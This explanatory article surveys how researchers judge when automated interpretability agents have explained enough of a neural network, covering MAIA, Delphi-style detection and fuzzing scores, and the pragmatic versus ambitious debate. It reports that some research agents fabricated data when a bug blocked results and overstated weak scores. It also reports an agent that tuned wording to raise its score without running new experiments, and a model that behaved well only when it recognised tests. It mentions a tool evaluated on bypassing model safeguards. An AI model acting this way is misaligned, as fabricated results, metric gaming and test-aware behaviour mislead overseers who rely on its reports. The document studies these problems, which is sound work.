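# How to tell when an automated interpretability agent has understood enough of a neural network

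## Agents that run experiments on neural networks

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network, and nobody decides in advance what any one of them is for, so researchers have to find out afterwards. An interpretability agent is an AI system, usually a language model with access to tools, that does part of this work. It proposes a hypothesis about the inside of another network (the subject model), tests it with experiments, and writes an explanation of what it found.

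Agents can write explanations much faster than people can check them, and the field has no agreed test for when an agent has understood enough. Researchers use several partial tests, such as whether an explanation predicts the subject model's behaviour, whether the explained parts can reproduce that behaviour on their own, and whether a rival explanation would do just as well.

### The parts of a network, and two ways to test them

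A neuron is the smallest part that researchers usually study. It takes in numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. In the simplest case, explaining a neuron means saying which inputs make its activation large. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, a paper from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), gives the example of a neuron in an image classifier that activates most strongly for birds and poles.

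An attention head is a larger component, found in language models. For each token (a word or a piece of a word), it computes how much weight to give to the other tokens it can see, and it carries over information from the ones with the most weight. A "previous-token head" puts its weight on the token just before. Such names can be imprecise. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested a head that earlier researchers had called a previous-token head on 150 samples of ordinary text. The previous token got the highest weight in only 42% of them.

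Neurons and concepts do not match one to one. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a single neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Conversely, OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that the image model CLIP can often recognise a photograph of San Francisco, though a search turned up no San Francisco neuron. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activity of many neurons at once. In a toy network of two neurons, "dog" might be the direction (0.6, 0.8). When the neurons' activations are 3 and 4, the strength of the dog feature is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. When they are 4 and −3, both neurons are active but the strength of the dog feature is zero. In real models, researchers often find such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the first model's activity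 as a sum of a few directions from a large set.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. In the standard example, a language model should complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers traced this ability in the language model GPT-2 Small to 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

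Ablation is one of two kinds of intervention that recur throughout this work. It switches a component off or replaces its output with an uninformative value, such as its average. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 70%, which falls to 30% when a researcher ablates one attention head. The drop measures how much the prediction depends on that head while the rest of the model keeps running.

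Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output it had on a different input. The researcher runs a second sentence, identical to the first except that *Mary* gave the drink, saves one head's output, and reruns the original sentence with the saved output in place. If the model's prediction shifts towards "John", the head carries information about which name appeared twice. Because the two sentences differ only in who gave the drink, patching narrows down what the head contributes, whereas ablation could only have shown that the head matters.

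### From labels to experiments

Automated explanation began with labelling neurons. MILAN, the MIT system behind the bird-and-pole example, learned from human annotations how to caption the image regions that most activate a neuron. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) then used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes a three-step method for explaining neurons and scoring the explanations. GPT-4 first read stretches of text together with a neuron's activations on them, and wrote a short explanation. It then simulated the activations of a neuron that fit this explanation. The score came from comparing the simulated activations with the real ones. OpenAI reported explanations scoring at least 0.8 for over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one per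 cent of the total, and conceded that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

Even a high score didn't establish what a neuron does in the model, because the method looked only at the inputs that activate it. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences, and the label "full stops" fits both. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested these explanations and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. It also found little or no evidence that the neurons caused what the model did with the concept in the explanation.

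Researchers still disagree about how many neurons have a readable meaning. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since argued in an essay that the field misread the evidence for messy neurons. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the 2023 project judged about 2% of neurons readable, while his preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B classified close to 90% of "neuron poles" (roughly, the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) as having one main job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. The two figures come from different models and methods, but some of the gap probably comes from different standards for calling a neuron explained.

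OpenAI's team had hoped for models that would form and test hypotheses as a researcher does. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) built such an agent for studying image models, called MAIA, in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. The same group had already tried a text-only agent on FIND, a benchmark of functions with known answers. MAIA runs on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It writes short Python programs, runs them, and uses the results to write the next one.

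The programs use a small set of tools. MAIA can search ImageNet, a large photograph collection, for the 15 images that activate a neuron most. It can generate new images from a text prompt, or change one thing in an existing image. It can also ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which has no knowledge of the earlier experiments, to describe what a set of images has in common. After each experiment, MAIA updates a list of hypotheses and writes the next test.

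### One neuron, step by step

MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes one of MAIA's investigations. A user asked which concepts a particular neuron in a vision model detects. MAIA first retrieved the images that activated the neuron most strongly, which showed people in formal dress and close-ups of chins and necks. From these images, it formed competing hypotheses that the neuron responds to facial expressions, to chins, or to neckties.

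The photographs alone could not show whether the neuron responded to neckwear, the chin or the expression, since pictures of people in formal dress tend to include all three. So MAIA made images that separated these features. In one experiment it added a bow tie to a picture of a human face, and the neuron's activation rose. The chin and the expression were there before the edit, so the rise is evidence that the neuron responds to neckwear. Rott Shaham and colleagues describe a further kind of test, with a bow tie on a pet and a bow tie on a child, which checks whether the neuron responds to the object in different settings.

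A run ends with a longer description and a short label. For this neuron, the evidence suggests that it responds to something worn at the neck, but it is less clear how narrow the label should be. The bow-tie edit supports "bow ties", but it would have given the same result if the neuron responded to all ties, or to anything formal under a chin. Each of those readings needs a separate edit to test it. MAIA is instructed to give a description that is both specific and complete, and to end the run based on its own confidence after "multiple experiments".

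MAIA sometimes reached a conclusion too soon. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that in some runs it generated one image that activated a neuron more than any of the photographs did, assumed that the neuron responded to what that image showed, and stopped. In their example, the image was an underwater scene, and MAIA gave an overly specific description without further testing. They call this confirmation bias, and they say that MAIA still needs human steering to avoid it and to avoid drawing conclusions from small samples. They tried to reduce the bias by using a fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe images without access to the current hypothesis, so that the hypothesis could not influence the descriptions.

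MAIA's instructions may be part of the problem. Rott Shaham and colleagues told it to update its hypotheses only when an image produced a higher activation than earlier experiments had. But the evidence against a wrong hypothesis is mostly low activations on images that should have produced high ones. An agent that followed the instruction strictly would keep looking for higher activations and ignore that evidence.

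### How good the descriptions were

Rott Shaham and colleagues evaluated MAIA on 100 neurons in each of three vision models. Eight human interpretability researchers described a quarter of the neurons using the same tools as MAIA. For each description, GPT-4 wrote prompts for seven images that should activate the neuron and seven that should not. The prompts from all the methods were pooled, and a second copy of GPT-4 chose the seven that fitted each description best and the seven that fitted it worst. The team then measured the neuron's activation on the resulting images. The table gives the average activation on the images that should have activated the neuron.

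| Subject model | MILAN (labels only) | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA beat MILAN on all three and came close to the experts on two, but it did poorly in some places that the averages don't show. In the last block of CLIP, MAIA's descriptions separated the two sets of images clearly, with an average activation of 4.90 against 1.39. In the first block the figures were 2.10 and 2.07, so the descriptions predicted almost nothing. The human descriptions did even worse there (1.65 against 2.15), which suggests that these neurons are hard to describe or that generated images are a poor way to test them.

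To check descriptions against known answers, the researchers also built 85 synthetic neurons out of an object detector. Some respond to one concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges picked which of two competing descriptions was closer to the true label. They preferred MAIA's to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the experts' 53% of the time. This is a good way to rank methods, but it cannot show that a description is right, because the judge has to pick one even when both are poor. Rott Shaham and colleagues say that their image test, too, mainly discriminates between labelling procedures.

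One experiment put MAIA's verdicts to use. The researchers trained a classifier on four dog breeds, each shown mostly against one kind of background, so the classifier could score well by recognising snow or sand. MAIA examined 50 neurons and kept the 22 that it judged to follow a breed whatever the background. A simple classifier built on those 22 reached 83.7% accuracy on images with the backgrounds switched, compared with 73.1% for the original model and 75.7% for 22 neurons that a standard statistical method had picked from the same skewed data. The statistical method reached 86.5% with 22 neurons when it was given a small balanced dataset, which MAIA never had. The gain over the original model is evidence that MAIA's verdicts were useful as a group, though any single verdict could still have been wrong.

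### What agents do now

Later agents study circuits in language models rather than single neurons in image models. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the list of components in a known circuit and asked it what each one does. In every round, the agent reads the last results, writes three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments. Its tools include activation patching and attention weights. The run ends when the agent returns a final hypothesis and requests no more experiments. Runs averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

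*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that answers plain-language questions about a model, such as whether a prediction rests on spurious features. It starts from an attribution graph, which maps the features that were active while the model produced one output and uses arrows to show the causal influence of one feature on another. Experts need hours to read such a graph. Circuit Oracle follows the arrows from feature to feature to answer the question. Tan and colleagues tested it on three tasks: finding spurious features, extracting knowledge that a model had learned to withhold, and getting past a model's safeguards by intervening on its features. On all three, it matched or beat task-specific methods that did not use the graph. Other systems divide the work among several agents. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with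 Agents* (2026), one agent directs others that extract features and explain them.

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* gives a candid account of daily work with such agents. The company gave its agent, Scribe, a genomics model called Evo 2, a sparse autoencoder and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. One of the features Scribe found is active on the genes for ribosomal RNA. Researchers at Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already found and published the same feature. Scribe has also looked for the neurons that let GPT-2 produce the digits of pi.

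Goodfire points out that an agent writing software can run the test suite and keep working until the tests pass. Research has no equivalent, so agents have trouble telling when an experiment is complete and whether its result is correct, and they tend to be too optimistic. Goodfire has seen agents invent data when a bug blocked the real results, describe an F1 score of 0.5 (on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1) as "meaningful signal", and accept a perfect 100% that came from an error. The company uses a second model as a critic to catch some of these problems. Its examples date from the time of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, and it expects many of these habits to fade as models improve. For now, human checking is the main bottleneck.

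### Stopping and relying

Whether an experiment is complete is a separate question from whether its result is correct. The agent has to answer the first to decide whether to run another experiment or write its report, and the people who receive the report have to answer the second to decide whether to rely on it. People usually use "enough" for both, so it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

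An agent can stop at a sensible moment and still produce a report that nobody should act on. MAIA's image generator and image editor sometimes ignored part of an instruction. If all the test images in a run were faulty in the same way, ten more like them would not help, so the agent would be right to stop even though readers should doubt the result. An agent may also stop far too early and happen to be correct, and a reader who can check the answer another way can still use it. Goodfire had good reason to believe in the ribosomal RNA feature because its own researchers had found it before, so the number of experiments that Scribe ran hardly matters. For a feature that nobody has seen before, which is what people want agents for, the reader has only the agent's record of its experiments and any tests that the explanation can pass.

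## Enough for what purpose

An agent's explanation of a network is sufficient for a question if someone who relies on it will answer that question as accurately as their decision requires. The same explanation can badly mislead someone who uses it to answer a different question.

### A neuron that detects age, or risk

In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford imagines a medical model with a neuron that activates for a patient aged 72. The neuron might detect age, risk factors in general, or numbers above 50. Suppose it detects risk, but an agent has labelled it "age".

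In most patients age and risk go together, so the mistake is hard to see. In an invented group of 100 patients, surgery is dangerous for 45 of the 50 older patients and 5 of the 50 younger ones, and the neuron activates for exactly those 50 high-risk patients. The label "age" predicts that it will activate for the 50 older patients, which is right for 90 of the 100. An agent that tested its label on patients drawn at random would probably report success.

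People can make some decisions well even when the neuron's label is wrong. If a hospital wants a rough forecast of when the neuron will activate on patients like these, the wrong label does little harm. An engineer can test whether the neuron affects advice about surgery by ablating it, regardless of its label. A reviewer could use the neuron to pick out cases for a second look, because a doctor will then judge each case from the notes.

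Barez worries about repairs. Suppose a doctor thinks the model gives too much weight to age and asks for a correction. Suppose also that the model advises against surgery whenever this neuron activates, which it does for 90% of older patients and 10% of younger ones. If an engineer removes the "age" neuron, the gap disappears and the repair would pass a check for age bias, but the model no longer warns about any of the 50 patients for whom surgery is dangerous. The label can also do harm without any edit. A doctor who reads that the model's advice was based on age may dismiss it because the patient is fit for 72, when the neuron was responding to a heart condition.

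Barez proposes that the agent generate patients for whom the labels predict different activations: a young one with many risk factors and an elderly one with few. If the neuron activates for the young patient and not the elderly one, "age" is wrong. If it activates only for people who are both elderly and at high risk, neither label is right alone, and the agent should test the combination. The agent stops once a hypothesis correctly predicts the neuron's behaviour "across diverse inputs". This condition is loose, because the 100 patients could be diverse in every other respect and still include only ten who help distinguish age from risk. Which distinctions the agent needs to test depends on the planned use. Removing age bias requires separating age from risk, which may be unnecessary if the only goal is a forecast for the same hospital.

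### Three kinds of claim

The evidence an agent needs also depends on the kind of claim it makes. The most modest claims describe what a component does on a stated range of inputs, such as "this neuron activates for high-risk adults at this hospital". To support such a claim, the agent needs to predict the component's behavior correctly on new inputs from that range, including inputs that should not activate the neuron. Some errors are tolerable, and the agent can report the error rate. If the agent tested only adults, the result doesn't show how the neuron responds to children.

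A claim about how the model produces a behaviour also needs evidence from interventions, because a neuron can activate reliably without affecting the output. Barez lists several mechanisms that could lead the model to advise against surgery. Age might directly suppress a recommendation to operate, or activate a general risk circuit that suppresses it. Either mechanism would produce the same advice for a given 72-year-old. The agent can distinguish them by checking whether other risk factors act through the same circuit, and then changing each step to see whether the next one changes as predicted.

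The most demanding kind of claim is an absence claim, such as "this model will never penalize a patient for their age". No number of clean tests can prove it, because any untested input could be a counterexample. If a model misbehaves on one input in 10,000, then 1,000 random tests will miss the problem about 90% of the time. Removing the "age" neuron wouldn't establish the claim even if the label were right, since the model may carry information about age elsewhere. Supporting an absence claim requires a determined search for counterexamples and an argument that covers the untested inputs. Audits for hidden behaviour depend on absence claims.

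### Why a complete record is not enough

It is tempting to avoid the question of purpose by asking the agent for everything. There is an argument that this can't work:

1. A full trace of a model's calculations is accurate and complete, yet it gives no understanding.
2. Understanding therefore needs compression, meaning a shorter description that leaves things out.
3. What a description can safely leave out depends on the question.
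4. So no threshold for "enough" holds for all purposes.

A computer can easily print a full trace of GPT-2 Small's computation, which includes well over 100 million multiplications for each token. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the central oddity of the field is that researchers know a network's weights exactly and can repeat any experiment perfectly, yet still don't understand how the network does its task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare these researchers to a physicist who could see and move every particle in the universe.

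A complete trace of a network's calculation does give a little understanding. Anyone who wants to know what the model outputs on one particular input, or after one particular change, can run the calculation and look. But the trace doesn't help with inputs that nobody has run, and it is complete only for the network itself. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, people mostly deal with systems that add tools, search or other models to a network, and a trace of the network alone can miss much of what such a system does.

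Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate the case for compression with a pendulum. Thousands of recorded positions reduce to one equation and a starting point, and the equation also gives positions that nobody recorded. Compression isn't sufficient, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. The amount of compression needed also varies by reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts the reader already has, and an AI agent could perhaps work with an explanation far too long for a person. When an agent reports that it has understood something, the people who rely on the report may therefore need a shorter explanation than the agent did.

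Philosophers of science have long argued that the right level of detail depends on the question. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, give an example from neuroscience, where one researcher treats a neuron's firing as a basic step and another explains it by the opening and closing of ion channels. The choice depends on what the researcher wants to know, and neither level is the true one.

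One could object that a network computes its answer in one particular way, so there must be one correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly agree. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that an explanation give the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which also concerns the steps in between. An explanation is explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer match the model's real ones. Suppose an explanation claims that the medical model adds up risk factors, while the model really compares the patient with similar cases from its training. The outputs might agree every time, but the explanation would still be wrong for every purpose.

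Even this stricter definition doesn't specify how closely the activations must match or which inputs belong in D. The purpose of the interpretation determines both. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim from Dmitry Vaintrob, "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and add that someone also has to choose the measure of precision.

The threshold for the most demanding purpose, such as guaranteeing a model's safety, does not suit every purpose. At maximal precision, an explanation captures noise along with the useful structure, and a doctor with ten minutes cannot use it. What counts as enough therefore depends on the purpose. But once someone has fixed the question, the range of inputs and the tolerable error, an explanation either is sufficient or isn't, and an agent can be wrong about which.

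### Qualities that count for any purpose

In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect "explanatory virtues", qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. They require any explanation of this kind to be falsifiable and to give a causal chain without gaps. Among those that qualify, they give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

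Accuracy is the probability that an explanation gives to the data it was built to fit, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data collected after someone proposed it. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit improves the score log Acc(E) − k(E), where Acc(E) is its accuracy and k(E) its complexity. For example, using invented numbers in bits, the label "neckties" for an image neuron might have a complexity of 40 and a log accuracy of −100, for a score of −140. Adding "except in dark photographs" adds 12 bits of complexity and raises the log accuracy only to −95, so the score falls to −147. Adding "or bow ties" instead also adds 12 bits of complexity but raises the log accuracy to −70, so the score rises to −122. Because this small edit improves the score, the original label was not hard to vary, and the agent should have kept working.

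Like the paired comparisons of MAIA's descriptions, the framework is designed to choose between competing explanations, so a high rank is no reason for an agent to stop. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count usefulness on a further task as one kind of fruitfulness, and researchers disagree about how much weight it should get.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, sets out one side of the debate. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks and now judges its understanding by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a problem it ultimately wants to solve.

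The change came partly from a bad experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on them and reduced their error in reconstructing a model's activity, but could not say what the remaining error meant or how small it had to be. It learned more from testing them on tasks. For instance, it had expected classifiers built from autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but found this was mostly false.

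Google DeepMind's main example of success comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They had a very incomplete picture of what was happening inside the model, but Google DeepMind concludes that "partial understanding sufficed".

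Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues against the pragmatists in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He wants to understand networks fully, by finding circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Roughly, the behaviour should survive when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, and fail without the circuit. Gao argues that a fix nobody understands can stop working without warning, and he compares relying on one to changing software settings at random until a program runs. He argues that understanding matters most when rival hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, as they would if a model were scheming, and when researchers want lessons that will apply to future models unlike today's.

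Gao admits that he has no watertight definition of full understanding. He says the field can still measure progress, because every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests available, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. His team can now explain some behaviours with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas the circuit for the Mary-and-John task, which he considers roughly similar in complexity, has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models designed to be easier to interpret.

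A comment on Gao's essay questions the word "fully". It argues that answering a question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it changes the answer, and that a modern model contains more detail than anyone can hold in mind. If Gao would accept strong arguments short of certainty, it adds, it is unclear how his programme still differs from the pragmatic one. Google DeepMind doesn't rule out that ambitious work will succeed, but wants it to show results on tasks too. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* instead challenges the pragmatic approach. It suggests that ambitious work could produce guarantees, such as assurance that an AI honestly reports its beliefs, and asks what the pragmatic equivalent would be. Google DeepMind holds that AI can go well without near-complete reverse-engineering. That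 may be true, but it doesn't provide a guarantee for those who need one, and ambitious interpretability hasn't provided one so far either.

Much of this dispute is about which claims people will need. Proxy tasks can show that an intervention works on a particular model today, while Gao is more concerned with how models produce their behaviour and whether a fix will last. Interpreting the Sonnet result requires a little of both. If the subtracted direction also carried concepts related to misalignment, subtracting it could have caused the 8% rather than revealed it. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but says that researchers have to check. The 8% figure alone can't show which happened, so someone has to find out what that direction does, but they don't have to reverse-engineer the whole of Sonnet to do so.

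### Whether an expert can catch the error

Barez proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice that the model is wrong. In his test, doctors see the explanation with a set of predictions, some of which the researchers know are wrong. The researchers measure how many errors the doctors catch, how quickly, and how often they reject a correct prediction. For comparison, other doctors see the predictions with no explanation, with the model's own account of its reasoning, or with a map of the parts of the input that influenced each prediction. An explanation that leads doctors to trust a wrong answer has failed, even if they like it. Barez reports no results from this test yet.

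In one of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The explanation shows that features for lung infection were strongly active and features for air travel were inactive. Barez takes the overlooked diagnosis to be jet lag. A doctor might instead suspect a blood clot in the lung, which is more urgent and can cause breathlessness after a long flight. The explanation is useful because it shows which fact the model did not use, and the doctor can then work out what that fact means for the diagnosis.

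An explanation may let an expert see a previously invisible error without capturing anything real about the model, though Barez also argues that such an explanation must have captured something real. A printed list of the causes of breathlessness has no connection to the model, but it might help the doctor just as much. So the test needs the separate check that Barez proposes, in which researchers change whatever is important according to the explanation and see whether the output changes as predicted.

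He also argues that if a repair based on an explanation fixes the problem, the explanation had found the right place. The 100 patients are a counterexample, because removing the mislabelled neuron closed the gap between old and young. A doctor who reviewed the new recommendations would soon notice high-risk patients going to surgery, because doctors know independently which patients are at risk. There may be no expert with that kind of independent knowledge to check a claim that a model has no hidden objective.

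## Predicting activations and behaviour from an explanation

Researchers can test an explanation by using it to make predictions, without needing an expert in its subject. By this criterion, an explanation is good enough when someone with only the explanation can predict what the component, or the whole model, will do on new inputs. Running the subject model on those inputs gives the right answers, so agents can repeat the test thousands of times.

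In OpenAI's work on GPT-2, GPT-4 had to predict how strongly a neuron would activate on each token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, made the task easier by treating an explanation as a rule for sorting texts into those that activate a feature and those that don't. They did this because a sparse autoencoder feature is inactive on almost all text, so most of the difficulty is in predicting whether it activates at all.

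### Detection and fuzzing

The Delphi software explains a feature in one pass. A language model reads 40 short texts that activate the feature, with the activating words marked, and writes a description. For the detection score, a second model, the judge, uses the description to predict which texts in a new set activate the feature.

Suppose the description is "the phrase 'so far'" and the test consists of these ten invented sentences:

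| Sentence | Feature activates | Judge predicts |
|---|---|---|
| We have raised £900 so far. | yes | yes |
| So far, nobody has complained. | yes | yes |
| It is her best novel so far. | yes | yes |
| The results so far look good. | yes | yes |
| The trial has gone well thus far. | yes | no |
| He lives so far away that we never meet. | no | yes |
| The bakery closes at noon. | no | no |
| Add the onions and stir. | no | no |
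| My brother plays the cello. | no | no |
| Rain fell all night. | no | no |

The judge finds 4 of the 5 activating sentences and rejects 4 of the 5 others. The detection score is the average of the two rates, (0.8 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.8. Guessing would score about 0.5. The better description "'so far' or 'thus far', meaning 'until now'" would correct both mistakes and raise the score to 1.

Fuzzing applies the same idea to single tokens. The judge sees a sentence with some words marked and predicts whether the feature activates on them. If the feature activates on "so", the judge should accept a copy of the first sentence with "so" marked and reject one with "raised" marked. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both scores, because a description that names the right words but ignores their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

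Detection and fuzzing are both cheap. Detection for 100,000 features costs about $590 with an open model as the judge, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of OpenAI's method. Both scores also agree moderately well with human ratings, with rank correlations across 81 descriptions of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection (1 would mean an identical ranking). That is good enough to sort thousands of descriptions, but the score for any one of them could easily be wrong.

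A detection score can also overstate how well an explanation picks out activating texts in ordinary use. Half of the texts in the example activate the feature, whereas Paulo and colleagues put the real share below 0.01%. Among a million ordinary texts, perhaps 100 would activate it. A judge with the error rates above would find 80 of those and wrongly flag about 200,000 others. The example exaggerates the problem, because random text rarely contains a near miss like "so far away". But even a judge that made no mistakes on 100 non-activating texts, the number used in Delphi's experiments, could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which would mean 30,000 false alarms in the million texts.

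### An agent against a one-pass pipeline

In the autumn 2025 round of the SPAR research programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne used these scores to test whether an agent explains features better than Delphi. They first read Delphi's descriptions of 50 features in a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, and judged that 19 had failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the inputs of features that are easier to understand by their effect on the output. Three were unclear or too long, and two were wrong, including "short substrings" for a feature that activates on tokens ending in "u".

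They then built an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5, with tools aimed at each kind of failure. It could sample texts from the whole range of activation strengths, look up which output tokens a feature promotes, and steer the model by amplifying or suppressing a feature while the model writes. The most useful tool tested a hypothesis on four kinds of text: texts that should activate the feature, texts that should not, matched pairs that differ in one element, and texts designed to break the hypothesis. For example, one feature seemed to respond to the word "video". The agent wrote sentences about music videos, and the results showed that the feature responds to recorded evidence rather than to videos in general. The agent could also save notes and score a draft explanation at any point. A run cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature.

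Human interpretability experts explained the same features using the public tools that the agent's tools were modelled on. The table gives the average scores on the 27 features that all three methods covered. For the embedding score, a small model turns the description and the texts into vectors. The score measures whether the activating texts are closer to the description than the other texts are.

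| Method | Average | Features won | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 83.8% | 13 | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |
| Agent | 81.6% | 13 | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Human experts | 67.6% | 1 | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |

So the agent's extra experiments bought nothing on these scores, and the experts came last by a wide margin. (The study's summary puts the experts at 58%, which is their detection score, beside the averages for the other two. The like-for-like figure is 67.6%.)

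One feature shows how odd the experts' result is. Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human description scored 59%. It listed "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and "to" in "to date". Because this covers everything that Delphi's description covers, a judge that applied it correctly should have recognised at least as many activating texts. The extra phrases could only have lowered the score if the non-activating texts had included "thus far" or "to date", which few random texts do. Most of the drop probably came from the judge misapplying the description because it was longer. On another feature, the human description scored 30.5%, well below chance, although it had passed manual tests.

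The agent learned to optimize its score. On one feature, it ran five rounds of tests on four theories, then tried 45 rephrasings for a gain of 2%, without running another experiment. A gain that small may not reflect a better explanation. If a test uses 200 texts, a score near 80% has a standard error of almost 3 points. The best of 45 equally good wordings, each tested on fresh texts, would then score about 6 points above its true accuracy by chance. If every wording is tested on the same texts, the agent can fit its wording to those texts.

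In several runs, the agent reached a correct explanation partway through, kept refining it, and finished with a worse one. Runs could last up to 350,000 tokens, and the agent lost track of what it had found early on. It also rarely used steering, which could have shown how a feature affects the output, because steering results did not improve its detection or fuzzing scores.

### Why the agent did not beat Delphi

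Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that the features themselves limit the scores. A sparse autoencoder can split one concept among several features or mix several concepts in one, and no short description of such a feature will predict its activity well. They found a correlation of 0.81 between the agent's and Delphi's scores across features. The best score any method achieved on a feature averaged 91.6% when the feature's activity was concentrated on one word and 76.7% when it was spread over many. They call these results, together with the experts' low scores, weak evidence for their suspicion.

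The experts' scores don't seem to show that higher detection scores were impossible. The experts were trying to satisfy the study's five criteria, such as covering edge cases and stating effects on the output, and a long description that does this is harder for a judge to apply. Their result shows that careful people's standards for a good explanation differ from what the detection score measures. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the one with the highest score beat both the agent and Delphi. Unless the script won by luck, because it picked the best of several noisy scores, neither method had reached a ceiling.

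A weak agent would also explain much of the result. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Parkhamchuk and Payne acknowledge that it forgot early findings and kept refining bad hypotheses when it should have started again. Haiku 4.5 was also the judge, so rescoring the experts' 27 descriptions with a stronger judge would be an easy way to find out how much of their deficit came from the judge.

In any case, the sample is too small to separate the agent from Delphi. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much such scores change when researchers vary things that shouldn't matter. When they drew a new set of activating texts from the same source, stable differences between features accounted for only 18% of the variation in detection scores in one model and 7% in another. The ten best-scoring features in one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten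 best in the next. Averages over about 250 features held fairly steady, but a gap of 2.2 points across 27 features can't support a ranking of the agent and Delphi. The comparison by type of feature is weaker still, because the two extreme groups have only five features each. The experts' deficit of more than 20 points on detection is probably too large to be noise, so the finding to keep from the agent study is that an explanation can improve by a researcher's standards while its score falls.

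### What the strongest activations hide

A description and its score both depend heavily on which texts the explainer and the judge see. Researchers usually show the explainer the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that this produces short, specific descriptions that fit the strongest activations and miss many of the weaker ones. Such a description looks excellent if the judge is also tested on the strongest activations. But weaker activations are the large majority (more than 98% in Parkhamchuk and Payne's data), and they look much noisier. Sampling from the whole range of activations raised average scores but sometimes produced descriptions too broad to mean much.

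Even a test that covers the whole range starts from texts on which the feature activated, so it can't show where the feature should have activated but didn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured a feature's sensitivity, which they define as the probability that it activates on texts similar to its activating examples. They gave a language model 15 activating examples, asked it for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many activated the feature. They did not use a written description, so a bad description could not lower the result.

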